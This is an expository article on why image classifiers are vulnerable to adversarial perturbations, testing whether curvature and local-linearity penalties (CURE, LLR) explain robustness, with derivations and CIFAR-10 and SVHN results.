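# Curvature and local-linearity regularization as tests of geometric explanations of adversarial vulnerability

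## How can a training penalty test why neural networks are easy to fool?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The function is now usually a neural network, a stack of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them. Training sets the weights by reducing errors on labelled pictures. Much of the research on fooling these networks uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers.

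Networks that classify these photographs well can fail on copies that look the same to a person. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. "Small" means the change stays within a radius ε under a stated norm. The most common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each input number separately, while the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line length of the whole change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested a standard network that labelled 94.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Its *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures it still labelled correctly under attack at that radius, was 0.0%.

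### Attacks, and training against them

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the *input gradient*, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input numbers.

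Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every input number by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the loss were exactly linear within the radius ε, no perturbation could raise it more than a single step based on the gradient at the starting point. When the loss curves, that gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes farther away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the result back within the radius whenever it goes outside.

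Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. They sought weights θ that minimise the average, over pictures x with labels y, of the worst loss within the radius:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so *adversarial training* approximates it. At each step, the trainer runs an attack, usually PGD, and then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD comes close to the maximum. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

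### Three things called flatness

Near a picture x, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after a perturbation δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient and H is the *input Hessian*, the 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian gives the rate at which that slope changes as the picture changes. *Loss curvature* is the size of H, measured by its largest eigenvalue (the bend along the most curved direction) or by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Many networks use ReLU, a nonlinearity made of two straight pieces. The scores of such a network are linear between creases, so their second derivatives at a single point are zero and don't measure how the scores bend in the surrounding neighbourhood. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues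 avoided this problem by comparing the input gradients at two points a finite distance apart.

The *decision boundary* between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie, and *boundary curvature* is how sharply that surface bends. Boundary curvature differs from loss curvature. For example, a two-class classifier with a linear score s = w·x has a flat boundary, but its cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), is curved, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability given to the true class. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed the boundary's principal curvatures at points close to CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and flattened it, and the training method mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images.

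A third usage concerns the weights. Here the picture stays fixed, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Researchers have long linked this kind of flatness to good performance on new data, but it can differ considerably from flatness in input space. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) plotted the loss in both spaces for two networks of the same design, each with about 90% accuracy on clean pictures. One had 0.0% robust accuracy and the other, trained adversarially, had 44.71%. Their loss surfaces looked alike in weight space, but in input space the loss rose sharply close to the picture for the first network and stayed low over a wider area for the second.

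Plots of this sort depend on the directions chosen, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, warn against judging weight-space flatness by eye. They also show that raw curvature values in weight space can mislead. Rescaling one network's weights moved its largest weight-space Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 down to 505 or up to 7,936 without changing its robustness. With measures that correct for scale, they did find a link between weight-space flatness and robustness on new images. The penalties discussed below act on the loss in input space.

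### Too linear, or too curved?

When researchers first described adversarial perturbations in 2013, they suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. On that view, misclassified points lie in tiny pockets throughout input space, close to ordinary images but almost never found by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear, rather than too nonlinear".

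Their argument needs only a weighted sum. For example, the lead of "cat" over "dog" might be a score computed from 3,072 inputs with weights that all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but the sizes of the weights add up to 30.72, so all the changes together lower it by 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. Any picture on which "cat" led by less than that is now classified as "dog". If the attacker had picked the signs at random, the typical shift would have been about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller, which fits the finding that networks tolerate random noise far better than chosen perturbations. This example involves no curvature. In general, changing each of n inputs by ε in this way shifts the score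 by εmn, where m is the average weight size, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each one stays invisible.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the success of FGSM as evidence that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave much like linear models. FGSM takes one straight step, which is the optimal attack on a linear model. On handwritten digits, with a large ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a deep network, which is not linear, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

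Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score grows with the number of inputs just as the shift does, so the ratio between them stays constant. They enlarged the digit images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, more than fifty times as many inputs, and the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier looked no fainter. They also built a toy problem in which half of each image is noise and the other half is plain black or plain white. A linear classifier solves it perfectly, and the only way to fool it along its gradient is to turn the plain half visibly grey. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to make a classifier easy to fool. In the worked example, a shift of 0.96 is harmless if "cat" usually leads by 10, and the εmn formula doesn't include the size of the lead.

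A second criticism is that real networks may not be linear over the relevant distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm for finding every point on a line at which a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next. The path from a picture to its FGSM-perturbed copy crossed many pieces, and tended to cross them more densely than a path in a random direction. This would matter little if neighbouring pieces had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the picture with the gradients along the path. The average discrepancy exceeded 250%. Plainer evidence of nonlinearity comes from the 2018 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in which FGSM at a radius of 4/255 left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 38.0% robust accuracy and 20-step PGD left it with 0.2%. If the loss were linear, the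 extra steps would have gained nothing. The slope at the picture therefore explains a good deal of that network's vulnerability, and changes in slope explain much of the rest.

The opposite explanation is that curvature makes networks easy to fool. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) studies single perturbations that each fool a classifier on most pictures. If the decision boundary were flat near each picture, the paper's bound on the size of such a perturbation would be too large to explain the tiny ones that exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations must exist if the boundary bends towards the pictures along directions that many pictures share, and that the size at which one is guaranteed to exist shrinks as the curvature grows. They concluded that large boundary curvature causes the vulnerability,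 contrary to the "too linear" view. However, their theorem covers only universal perturbations, not those an attacker tailors to each picture. Later measurements by Paiton and colleagues also complicate the explanation a little. They found both signs of curvature at every boundary point, and in normally trained networks the boundary tended, on average, to bend away from the picture.

Some of the conflict comes from wording. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), describes networks that behave almost like linear classifiers in most directions and curve strongly in a few adversarial ones, so an observer can find either property depending on which directions they examine. The Taylor expansion also separates slope from curvature, which the slogans conflate. A steep slope can move an image across the boundary without any curvature, as in the worked example, and curvature can add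 to the slope's effect. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a nonlinear network to learn a function that stays constant near each training point but gives different answers at different points. Such a function is flat around each point and has to bend somewhere between them.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the curvature or the steepness of the loss near an image makes a network easy to fool. If curvature is responsible, removing it should make the network harder to fool. If steepness is responsible, removing curvature should help only to the extent that it also makes the loss less steep.

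### From correlation to intervention

Adversarially trained networks are flatter near the data by several measures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the ordinary network described above for a few more passes on adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 became 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the gap between the weak and the strong attack shrank from 38 points to four. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks over the same distance.

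These are correlations, as Sotoudeh and Thakur noted. The extra linearity might contribute to robustness, robustness might produce the linearity, or a third variable might drive both. All three are plausible. Adversarial training requires a low loss everywhere within the radius, and cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the loss has little room to curve. The flatness could therefore be just a by-product of keeping the loss low. As for a third variable, adversarial training may shrink the input gradient or make the network rely on different features of the image, and the curvature may fall along with these changes.

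A training penalty offers a way to separate the possibilities. The experimenter trains on

L(x) + γ · R(x)

where R measures how much the loss bends around x and γ sets how much that counts. The label loss comes from unperturbed pictures only, so the network never practises on adversarial examples, and yet it has to become flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their curvature regularization (CURE) to decide whether low curvature is the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of 2019 follows a similar plan and penalises the worst error of the linear approximation within ε.

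The causal claim gains support only if the penalty lowers curvature on test pictures as well as training pictures, and robust accuracy rises as curvature falls. The gain must also come close to that of adversarial training with the same architecture, data, radius and attack, at a similar accuracy on clean pictures. A gain half that size would suggest that flatness is only one of several causes, or that the penalty imposes it imperfectly. Even a full match would show only that imposing flatness is enough to produce robustness, which makes it plausible, but not certain, that adversarial training works the same way.

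### What would spoil the test

The first danger is that the penalty changes something besides curvature. Training can reduce a network's Hessian only by changing its weights, and those changes can affect other properties too, most obviously the size of the input gradient. The theoretical bounds that accompany CURE depend on both gradient size and curvature, so if a penalty lowers both, an experimenter can't tell which reduction made the network more robust.

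Curvature can also fall without making the network any harder to fool. In the linear two-class example, dividing all the weights by ten lowers the loss curvature near the boundary by a factor of about a hundred, but the boundary doesn't move, so every picture keeps its label and its distance to the boundary. The ordinary loss term discourages shrinking the weights this way, because less confident predictions raise it, but how strongly it does so depends on γ.

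The second danger is that the penalty defeats only the attack used to measure robustness. In *gradient masking*, a network appears robust because its gradients misdirect the attack, although adversarial perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term for a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masking is among the most common reasons that a defence looks effective but later breaks.

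Masking can come from too much curvature. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training against single-step attacks has a degenerate solution. The network can develop sharp bends right next to the data instead of becoming robust, so that the one gradient the attacker computes points in a useless direction. In a large ImageNet classifier trained this way, the average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network produced an error rate of 36.3%, against 26.6% for those computed on the classifier itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so this reversal shows that the gradients were masked.

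A curvature penalty directly discourages bends of this kind, at least at the scale on which it measures them, but it does not prevent masking by saturation. If a network is so confident that the probability of error is around 10⁻¹⁸, computer arithmetic may round the loss and its gradient to zero. The computed loss surface is then flat at the picture, so FGSM has no direction to follow, even though the decision boundary may be no farther away than before.

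The remedy is to test the network with attacks that fail in different ways: attacks with more gradient steps, perturbations computed on other networks, gradient-free searches, and AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks commonly used as a benchmark. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran a small comparison of this kind on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. A network trained on FGSM examples of radius 16/255 had 77% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 71% on clean images, but 0% under both PGD and AutoAttack. A network trained with CURE had 40.5% accuracy under FGSM, 35.5% under PGD and 33.5% under AutoAttack.

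## Does penalising the curvature of the loss make a network robust?

CURE grew out of measurements of how adversarial training changes the loss around an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. They chose fine-tuning over training from scratch so that the networks before and after would differ as little as possible apart from their exposure to adversarial examples. They generated the perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

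Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then measured each network's *curvature profile*, the sorted list of all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Each eigenvalue measures how much the loss bends along one direction. Averaged over 100 random test pictures, the ordinary network's profile had a few large eigenvalues, but the loss hardly bent in most directions. Fine-tuning shrank the large eigenvalues drastically. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's profile is plotted on a scale from about −2 to 4, while a close-up of the fine-tuned network's profile uses a scale from −0.04 to 0.06 and cuts off the ordinary network's values outside that range. Slices through input space also showed that the fine-tuned network's decision boundary was flatter and farther from the picture.

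Adversarial fine-tuning made the network harder to fool, and the flattening reduced how much an attacker gains from extra computation. At radius 4/255, the accuracy gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD fell from 38 points to four. The gap between DeepFool and seven-step PGD also shrank. The ordinary network kept 11.0% accuracy under DeepFool and 0.5% under seven-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 57.5% and 57.2%.

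### How curvature brings an error closer

To see why a flatter loss might help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analysed a classifier with two classes. With cross-entropy, such a classifier mislabels a picture once the loss passes log 2, or about 0.69, because the probability of the true class has then dropped below one half. Let c be the gap between that threshold and the loss at the picture. The analysis replaces the true loss with the quadratic Taylor approximation from the previous section, in which g is the gradient and H the Hessian, and looks for r*, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 length that raises the approximated loss by c. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed not to be negative, and let u be the unit vector along which the loss bends by ν. Their Theorem 1 puts the length of r* between two bounds:

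(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

A perturbation of length α can raise the linear term by at most ‖g‖α and the quadratic term by at most ½να². It can therefore fool the classifier only if ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c, and the smallest such α is the lower bound. For the upper bound, suppose the attacker moves along u or −u, whichever raises the loss more. The loss then rises by |g·u|α + ½να², which reaches c when α equals the upper bound, so the shortest fooling perturbation can't be longer than that.

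The two bounds coincide when the gradient lies along u, and the formula then gives the exact distance. Take that case with c = 1. (With cross-entropy c can't exceed 0.69, but a round number keeps the arithmetic simple.)

- With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0, the distance is 1.
- With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 4, the distance is (1/4)(√9 − 1) = 0.5. The slope supplies half of the rise in the loss and the bend supplies the other half.
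- With a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 0, the distance is also 0.5, and the slope supplies the whole rise.

Adding curvature to a gentle slope therefore shortens the distance to an error here as much as doubling the slope does, so we can't tell from that distance which of the two is responsible.

Real gradients lie only partly along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The bounds are still fairly tight. With a gradient of 1, a curvature of 4 and c = 1, a cosine of 0.43 puts the distance between 0.50 and 0.61, and a cosine of 0.90 puts it between 0.50 and 0.52. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, which is −7 in this example because it is informative only when the curvature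 is small.

Both bounds fall as ν rises if the gradient and the loss at the picture stay fixed, but training doesn't keep them fixed. If a penalty takes a network from the second case in the list to the third, it removes all of the curvature, but the slope doubles and an attacker needs exactly the same distance as before. The gap c can also change, because a network that becomes less confident on clean pictures starts closer to the threshold.

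The quadratic approximation can also greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. Consider a linear two-class score with a weight vector of length 1 and a picture on which the true class leads by 5, so that the boundary is exactly 5 away. At the picture, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of about 0.0067, a curvature of about 0.0066 and a gap c of about 0.686. The gradient lies along u, so the bounds in Theorem 1 coincide, at 13.4. This is far too large because the loss bends much more on the way to the boundary, where its curvature reaches 0.25. The lower bound is therefore not a guaranteed safe distance for the true loss.

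Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved a bound that does. They worked with f, the lead of the true class's score over its rival, and for each radius R they took K_R, the largest curvature of f anywhere within R of the picture. Any perturbation δ that fools the classifier then satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ max over R > 0 of min { R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½ R · K_R) }

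For the linear score, the lead is 5, the gradient is 1 and the curvature is zero everywhere, so the bound gives the correct distance of 5. This version supports the same qualitative conclusion, that bending near a picture can bring an error closer, and it doesn't depend on a quadratic approximation. However, the largest curvature in a whole neighbourhood is hard to compute for a deep network. When Mustafa and colleagues turned their bound into a training penalty, they used the curvature at the picture itself instead.

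### From the Hessian to a training penalty

Penalties on second derivatives predate the study of adversarial perturbations. According to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), Bishop proposed one in 1993 and noted that it multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of inputs. In 2011 Rifai and colleagues avoided most of that extra computation by comparing the gradient at a data point with gradients at random nearby points. The derivation of CURE begins in much the same way.

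The aim is to make every eigenvalue λ of H small, whatever its sign, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum equals the square of the Frobenius norm, and an average over random vectors gives the same number:

Σ λᵢ² = ‖H‖_F² = E ‖Hz‖², where the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution

The second equality holds because ‖Hz‖² = zᵀH²z. The products of different entries of z average to zero and the square of each entry averages to one, which leaves only the diagonal of H², and the diagonal entries add up to Σ λᵢ². The Hessian has more than nine million entries, but this formula needs only the vector Hz. Two gradients are enough to approximate that:

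Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

The remaining expense is the average over z. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, a random direction usually misses the bends that matter. If a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 4 and the rest are zero, a typical random unit vector gives ‖Hz‖ of about 0.07, and a unit vector with a cosine of 0.43 to the bent direction gives 1.7. Earlier work had identified the gradient as a direction of high curvature, and the cosines above agree. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a single direction for each picture,

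z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖

which is the direction of the FGSM attack, scaled to length 1. They took the sign because they planned to test against ℓ∞ perturbations, and the unmodified gradient gave almost identical results. With the factor 1/h² absorbed into the weight γ, the network trains on

L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Mustafa and colleagues describe the curvature penalty as simply a penalty on a difference of gradients, and doubt that measuring curvature in one direction is enough. They trained an undefended network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and compared the curvature along the gradient with the largest curvature an optimiser could find. The curvature along the gradient was typically lower by about 5, and for some images the gap was much larger.

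However, they measured the Hessian of the score lead, while CURE penalises the Hessian of the loss. The two differ in a way that favours CURE. For two classes, with s the score lead and p the probability of the true class,

H = p(1 − p) ∇s∇sᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²s

The first part of the curvature comes from the cross-entropy function and lies only along the gradient, while the second comes from curvature in the score itself and can lie in any direction. As the score becomes straighter, a larger share of the total curvature lies along the gradient, which may be one reason the average cosine rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. The training record also suggests that penalising only one direction per picture works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm of the loss Hessian from 100 random directions and found that it fell throughout training.

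The same formula explains why the step h has to be finite in a ReLU network. In such a network ∇²s is zero at almost every point, so a penalty on the exact Hessian would act only on the first part of the formula and ignore the creases. Suppose that, along some line, the slope of the loss is 0 up to a crease at distance 0.1 and 5 beyond it. The second derivative at the starting point is 0, and the slopes at distances 0 and 0.05 are equal, but the slopes at distances 0 and 1 differ by 5. Only the longer step detects the crease, which an attacker who can move that far will reach.

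Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose h = 1.5 for CIFAR-10. A sign vector over 3,072 inputs has length √3072, about 55, so this step moves each input by 1.5/55, or 0.027. If images are scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 7/255, close to the attack radius of 8/255, and x + hz is nearly the image that FGSM would produce. The paper gives a pixel range of 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would move each input by less than a thirtieth of one brightness level. The 0 to 1 scale seems likelier, since the finite step was meant to capture how the gradient changes over the neighbourhood an attacker can use.

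### What the penalty achieved

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks that had finished ordinary training. They raised h from 0 to its final value over the first five epochs and set γ to 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for the much larger WideResNet-28×10. On SVHN they used h = 1.25 and raised γ in stages from 4 to 12. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attack. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD at 12/255 on SVHN.

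| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28×10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.6% / 0.0% | 96.3% / 0.9% |
| CURE | 81.2% / 36.3% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 91.1% / 28.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% / 43.7% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 93% / 33% |

Compared with the ordinary network, CURE raises robust accuracy by 83% as much as adversarial training does in the first column, 90% as much in the second and 86% as much in the third. It also lowers clean accuracy by about as much as adversarial training does, which is about 14 points for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable and acknowledge that CURE is slightly worse.

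The comparison is looser than it looks, because the table's bottom row comes from other researchers' papers. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who tested a "simple" residual network and a version with layers ten times wider. The 43.7% in the ResNet-18 column is for the simple network, whose layers are much narrower than those of a standard ResNet-18. Widening the network raised PGD accuracy to 45.8%, so adversarial training on a standard ResNet-18 would probably have done better than 43.7%, and the 7.4-point figure probably understates the gap. Researchers later found that stopping adversarial training early, before it overfits, brings PGD accuracy at this radius to about 57%.

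Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, training the same ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. They attacked the networks with PGD under the ℓ2 norm. At radius 0.1, the ordinary network kept 37.6% accuracy, the CURE network 61.3% and the adversarially trained network 64.7%. At radius 0.2, the figures were 16.1%, 39.0% and 45.0%. CURE again achieved most of adversarial training's gain over the ordinary network, 87% of it at the smaller radius and 79% at the larger, and its clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of adversarial training's. However, these attacks are much milder than those that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, since at the smaller radius the ordinary network still classified more than a third of the images correctly.

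Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the penalty takes two backward passes through the network, while a strong attack takes around ten. This speed advantage per epoch can disappear in practice, because the trainer has to differentiate through the gradients. Srinivas and colleagues measured about 500 seconds per epoch for both CURE and adversarial training with a three-step attack, compared with 100 seconds for ordinary training. Any large reduction in training time has to come from CURE needing only 20 epochs on top of an existing network.

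### Did the penalty merely confuse the attack?

A network trained to have similar gradients at nearby points might also have gradients that cause PGD to miss adversarial perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for this on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet by running PGD for more steps. If 20 steps had been too few, a longer attack should have found many more perturbations. Accuracy was 41.4% with 20 steps and 41.1% with both 40 and 100.

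They also ran SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an attack that never uses the network's gradients. It evaluates the loss at pairs of randomly chosen nearby points and uses the differences to estimate which way to move. SPSA can do much better than PGD against a network with masked gradients. Here it did worse than PGD, leaving the network with 44.5% accuracy. An average could hide pictures on which only SPSA succeeds, so they also compared the two attacks picture by picture on 1,000 test images. They measured how far the true class's score led or trailed after each attack. The two attacks gave nearly the same value for most pictures, and SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation for only a few.

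The perturbations offer weaker evidence of the same kind. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the CURE network on SVHN, the altered house numbers began to resemble the digits that the network mistook them for. Other researchers had reported the same effect in adversarially trained networks.

These checks make it unlikely that masking produced most of the gain. They can't exclude a modest overestimate, because SPSA also climbs the loss using estimated slopes and can fail where those slopes aren't useful. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of CURE networks somewhat further, as in the small comparison by Gomes described earlier, but most of that accuracy remains.

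### Why CURE falls short of adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining gap. First, adversarial training may control higher-order effects, meaning changes in the loss that a quadratic approximation leaves out. The linear classifier above, whose curvature rises from 0.0066 at the picture to 0.25 at the boundary, shows how large these effects can be. CURE compares gradients at only two points, and the loss can change differently between them, beyond them or in other directions. Second, they may have chosen poor values for γ and h. The ResNet-18 and WideResNet columns can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the two networks differ in both size and the value of γ.

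A third possibility follows from their theorem. The penalty is zero for any linear loss, however steep it is. Adversarial training tries to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture, which rises with both slope and curvature. A network could therefore match adversarial training in curvature and still be less robust because its loss is steeper.

The curvature profiles bear on this, but not very directly. On CIFAR-10, the CURE ResNet-18 and the adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-18 had very similar profiles. If the two networks differed clearly in robustness, curvature at the picture could not be the whole explanation. But the 43.7% figure is not for this fine-tuned network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tabulate its accuracy only at 4/255, whereas CURE's is tabulated at 8/255.

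The later run on CIFAR-100 fits a simpler explanation, that the penalty only partly flattens the loss. Srinivas and colleagues measured the average size of the largest Hessian eigenvalue on test images and found about 6,060 for the ordinary network, 980 for the CURE network and 500 for the adversarially trained one. CURE removed much of the curvature but left about twice as much as adversarial training did, and the CURE network was somewhat less robust than the adversarially trained one.

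### Is lower curvature the cause?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the drop in curvature is "a driving effect that causes the robustness to increase" rather than a by-product of adversarial training.

The best support for this comes from comparing CURE with FGSM training. When Mądry and colleagues trained their two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples, the networks scored 90.9% and 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. CURE uses the same direction as FGSM, but its networks withstand PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss at one perturbed point, which still allows the sharp bends that Tramèr and colleagues described, while CURE penalises those bends. Penalising changes in the gradient along this direction therefore provides robustness to PGD that lowering the loss at the perturbed point does not, which is hard to explain if flatness has no effect of its own.

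Curvature and robustness change together during training, but this is much weaker evidence that lower curvature contributes to robustness. Over the 20 epochs of CURE, the Hessian norm fell steadily as PGD accuracy rose. Any property that the penalty changes gradually would show the same pattern, whether or not it contributes to robustness.

One property that changes is steepness. The linear two-class score shows how closely the penalty ties the two together. Let p be the probability of the true class at the picture and p′ its probability at x + hz. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)w, where w is the weight vector, so the CURE penalty works out to

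‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² = (p − p′)² · ‖w‖²

The score has no bends, yet the penalty is positive whenever the perturbation changes the probability. Like the curvature itself, the penalty falls when training merely shrinks all the weights. If the true class leads by 2 and the step lowers the lead by 3, halving the weights cuts the penalty about twelvefold without moving the boundary. Training may instead make the score less steep relative to its lead, which moves the boundary away from the picture. The gentler slope then makes the network more robust and also lowers the loss curvature. Deep networks show a change of this kind, since the CURE network of Srinivas and colleagues had an average input gradient less than half the ordinary network's.

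The formula also makes CURE look more like adversarial training. On the more likely reading of h, x + hz is nearly an FGSM example, so the penalty is small when the network gives the true class about the same probability on that example as on the clean picture. CURE never directly minimises the loss on a perturbed picture, but for pictures that the network labels confidently and correctly, it favours weights that keep the perturbed copy correct too.

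Even if a penalty changed only the curvature and made a network robust, this would not show that adversarial training also makes networks robust by reducing curvature. Showing that would require running adversarial training while preventing the curvature from falling, and finding that the network does not become robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not attempt this experiment.

Mustafa and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating curvature. One of their penalties acts on the size of the gradient of each score lead. The other adds a term for the largest bend of that lead, which they find with ten optimisation steps instead of assuming it lies along the gradient. Because the penalty acts on the scores and not on the loss, it excludes the cross-entropy part of the curvature. They tested each network with two versions of PGD, each with 50 steps and ten random restarts,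 and counted the worse result. On MNIST, both penalties and adversarial training were effective up to a radius of 4.0, and beyond it the penalty with the curvature term did better than the gradient penalty alone. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, the curvature term again helped, although adversarial training was better than both penalties up to the same radius. Penalising curvature therefore seems to add something to a gradient penalty, at least for small networks on simple pictures. But the added term may also have made the scores less steep, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of curvature from that of steepness.

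## Does forcing the loss to be locally linear make a network robust?

CURE's two gradients can miss bends in the loss elsewhere within the attack radius. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) proposed searching the whole neighbourhood for the point where the loss departs furthest from a straight line, and penalizing the departure there. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, which often produces networks that withstand only weak attacks when it uses only a few attack steps. They expected a network with a nearly linear loss to need far fewer steps.

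### The local linearity measure

With g for the input gradient, as before, the first-order Taylor expansion predicts that a perturbation δ changes the loss from L(x) to L(x) + g·δ. The error of that prediction is

e(δ) = L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ

and the local linearity measure is the largest error anywhere within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |e(δ)|

(This γ is a property of the network at a picture, unlike the γ in CURE's objective, which is a weight that the experimenter sets.)

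For a smooth loss and a small radius, γ and the Hessian give much the same information. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that the error equals half the second derivative of the loss along δ, plus terms of third order and higher. At larger radii those extra terms can dominate. For example, suppose the earlier linear two-class score has a weight vector of length 1 and the true class leads by 5 on a picture. The boundary is then 5 away, and the loss there is 0.693. Linear extrapolation from the picture gives 0.040, so the error is 0.653. The Hessian at the picture accounts for only 0.083 of it.

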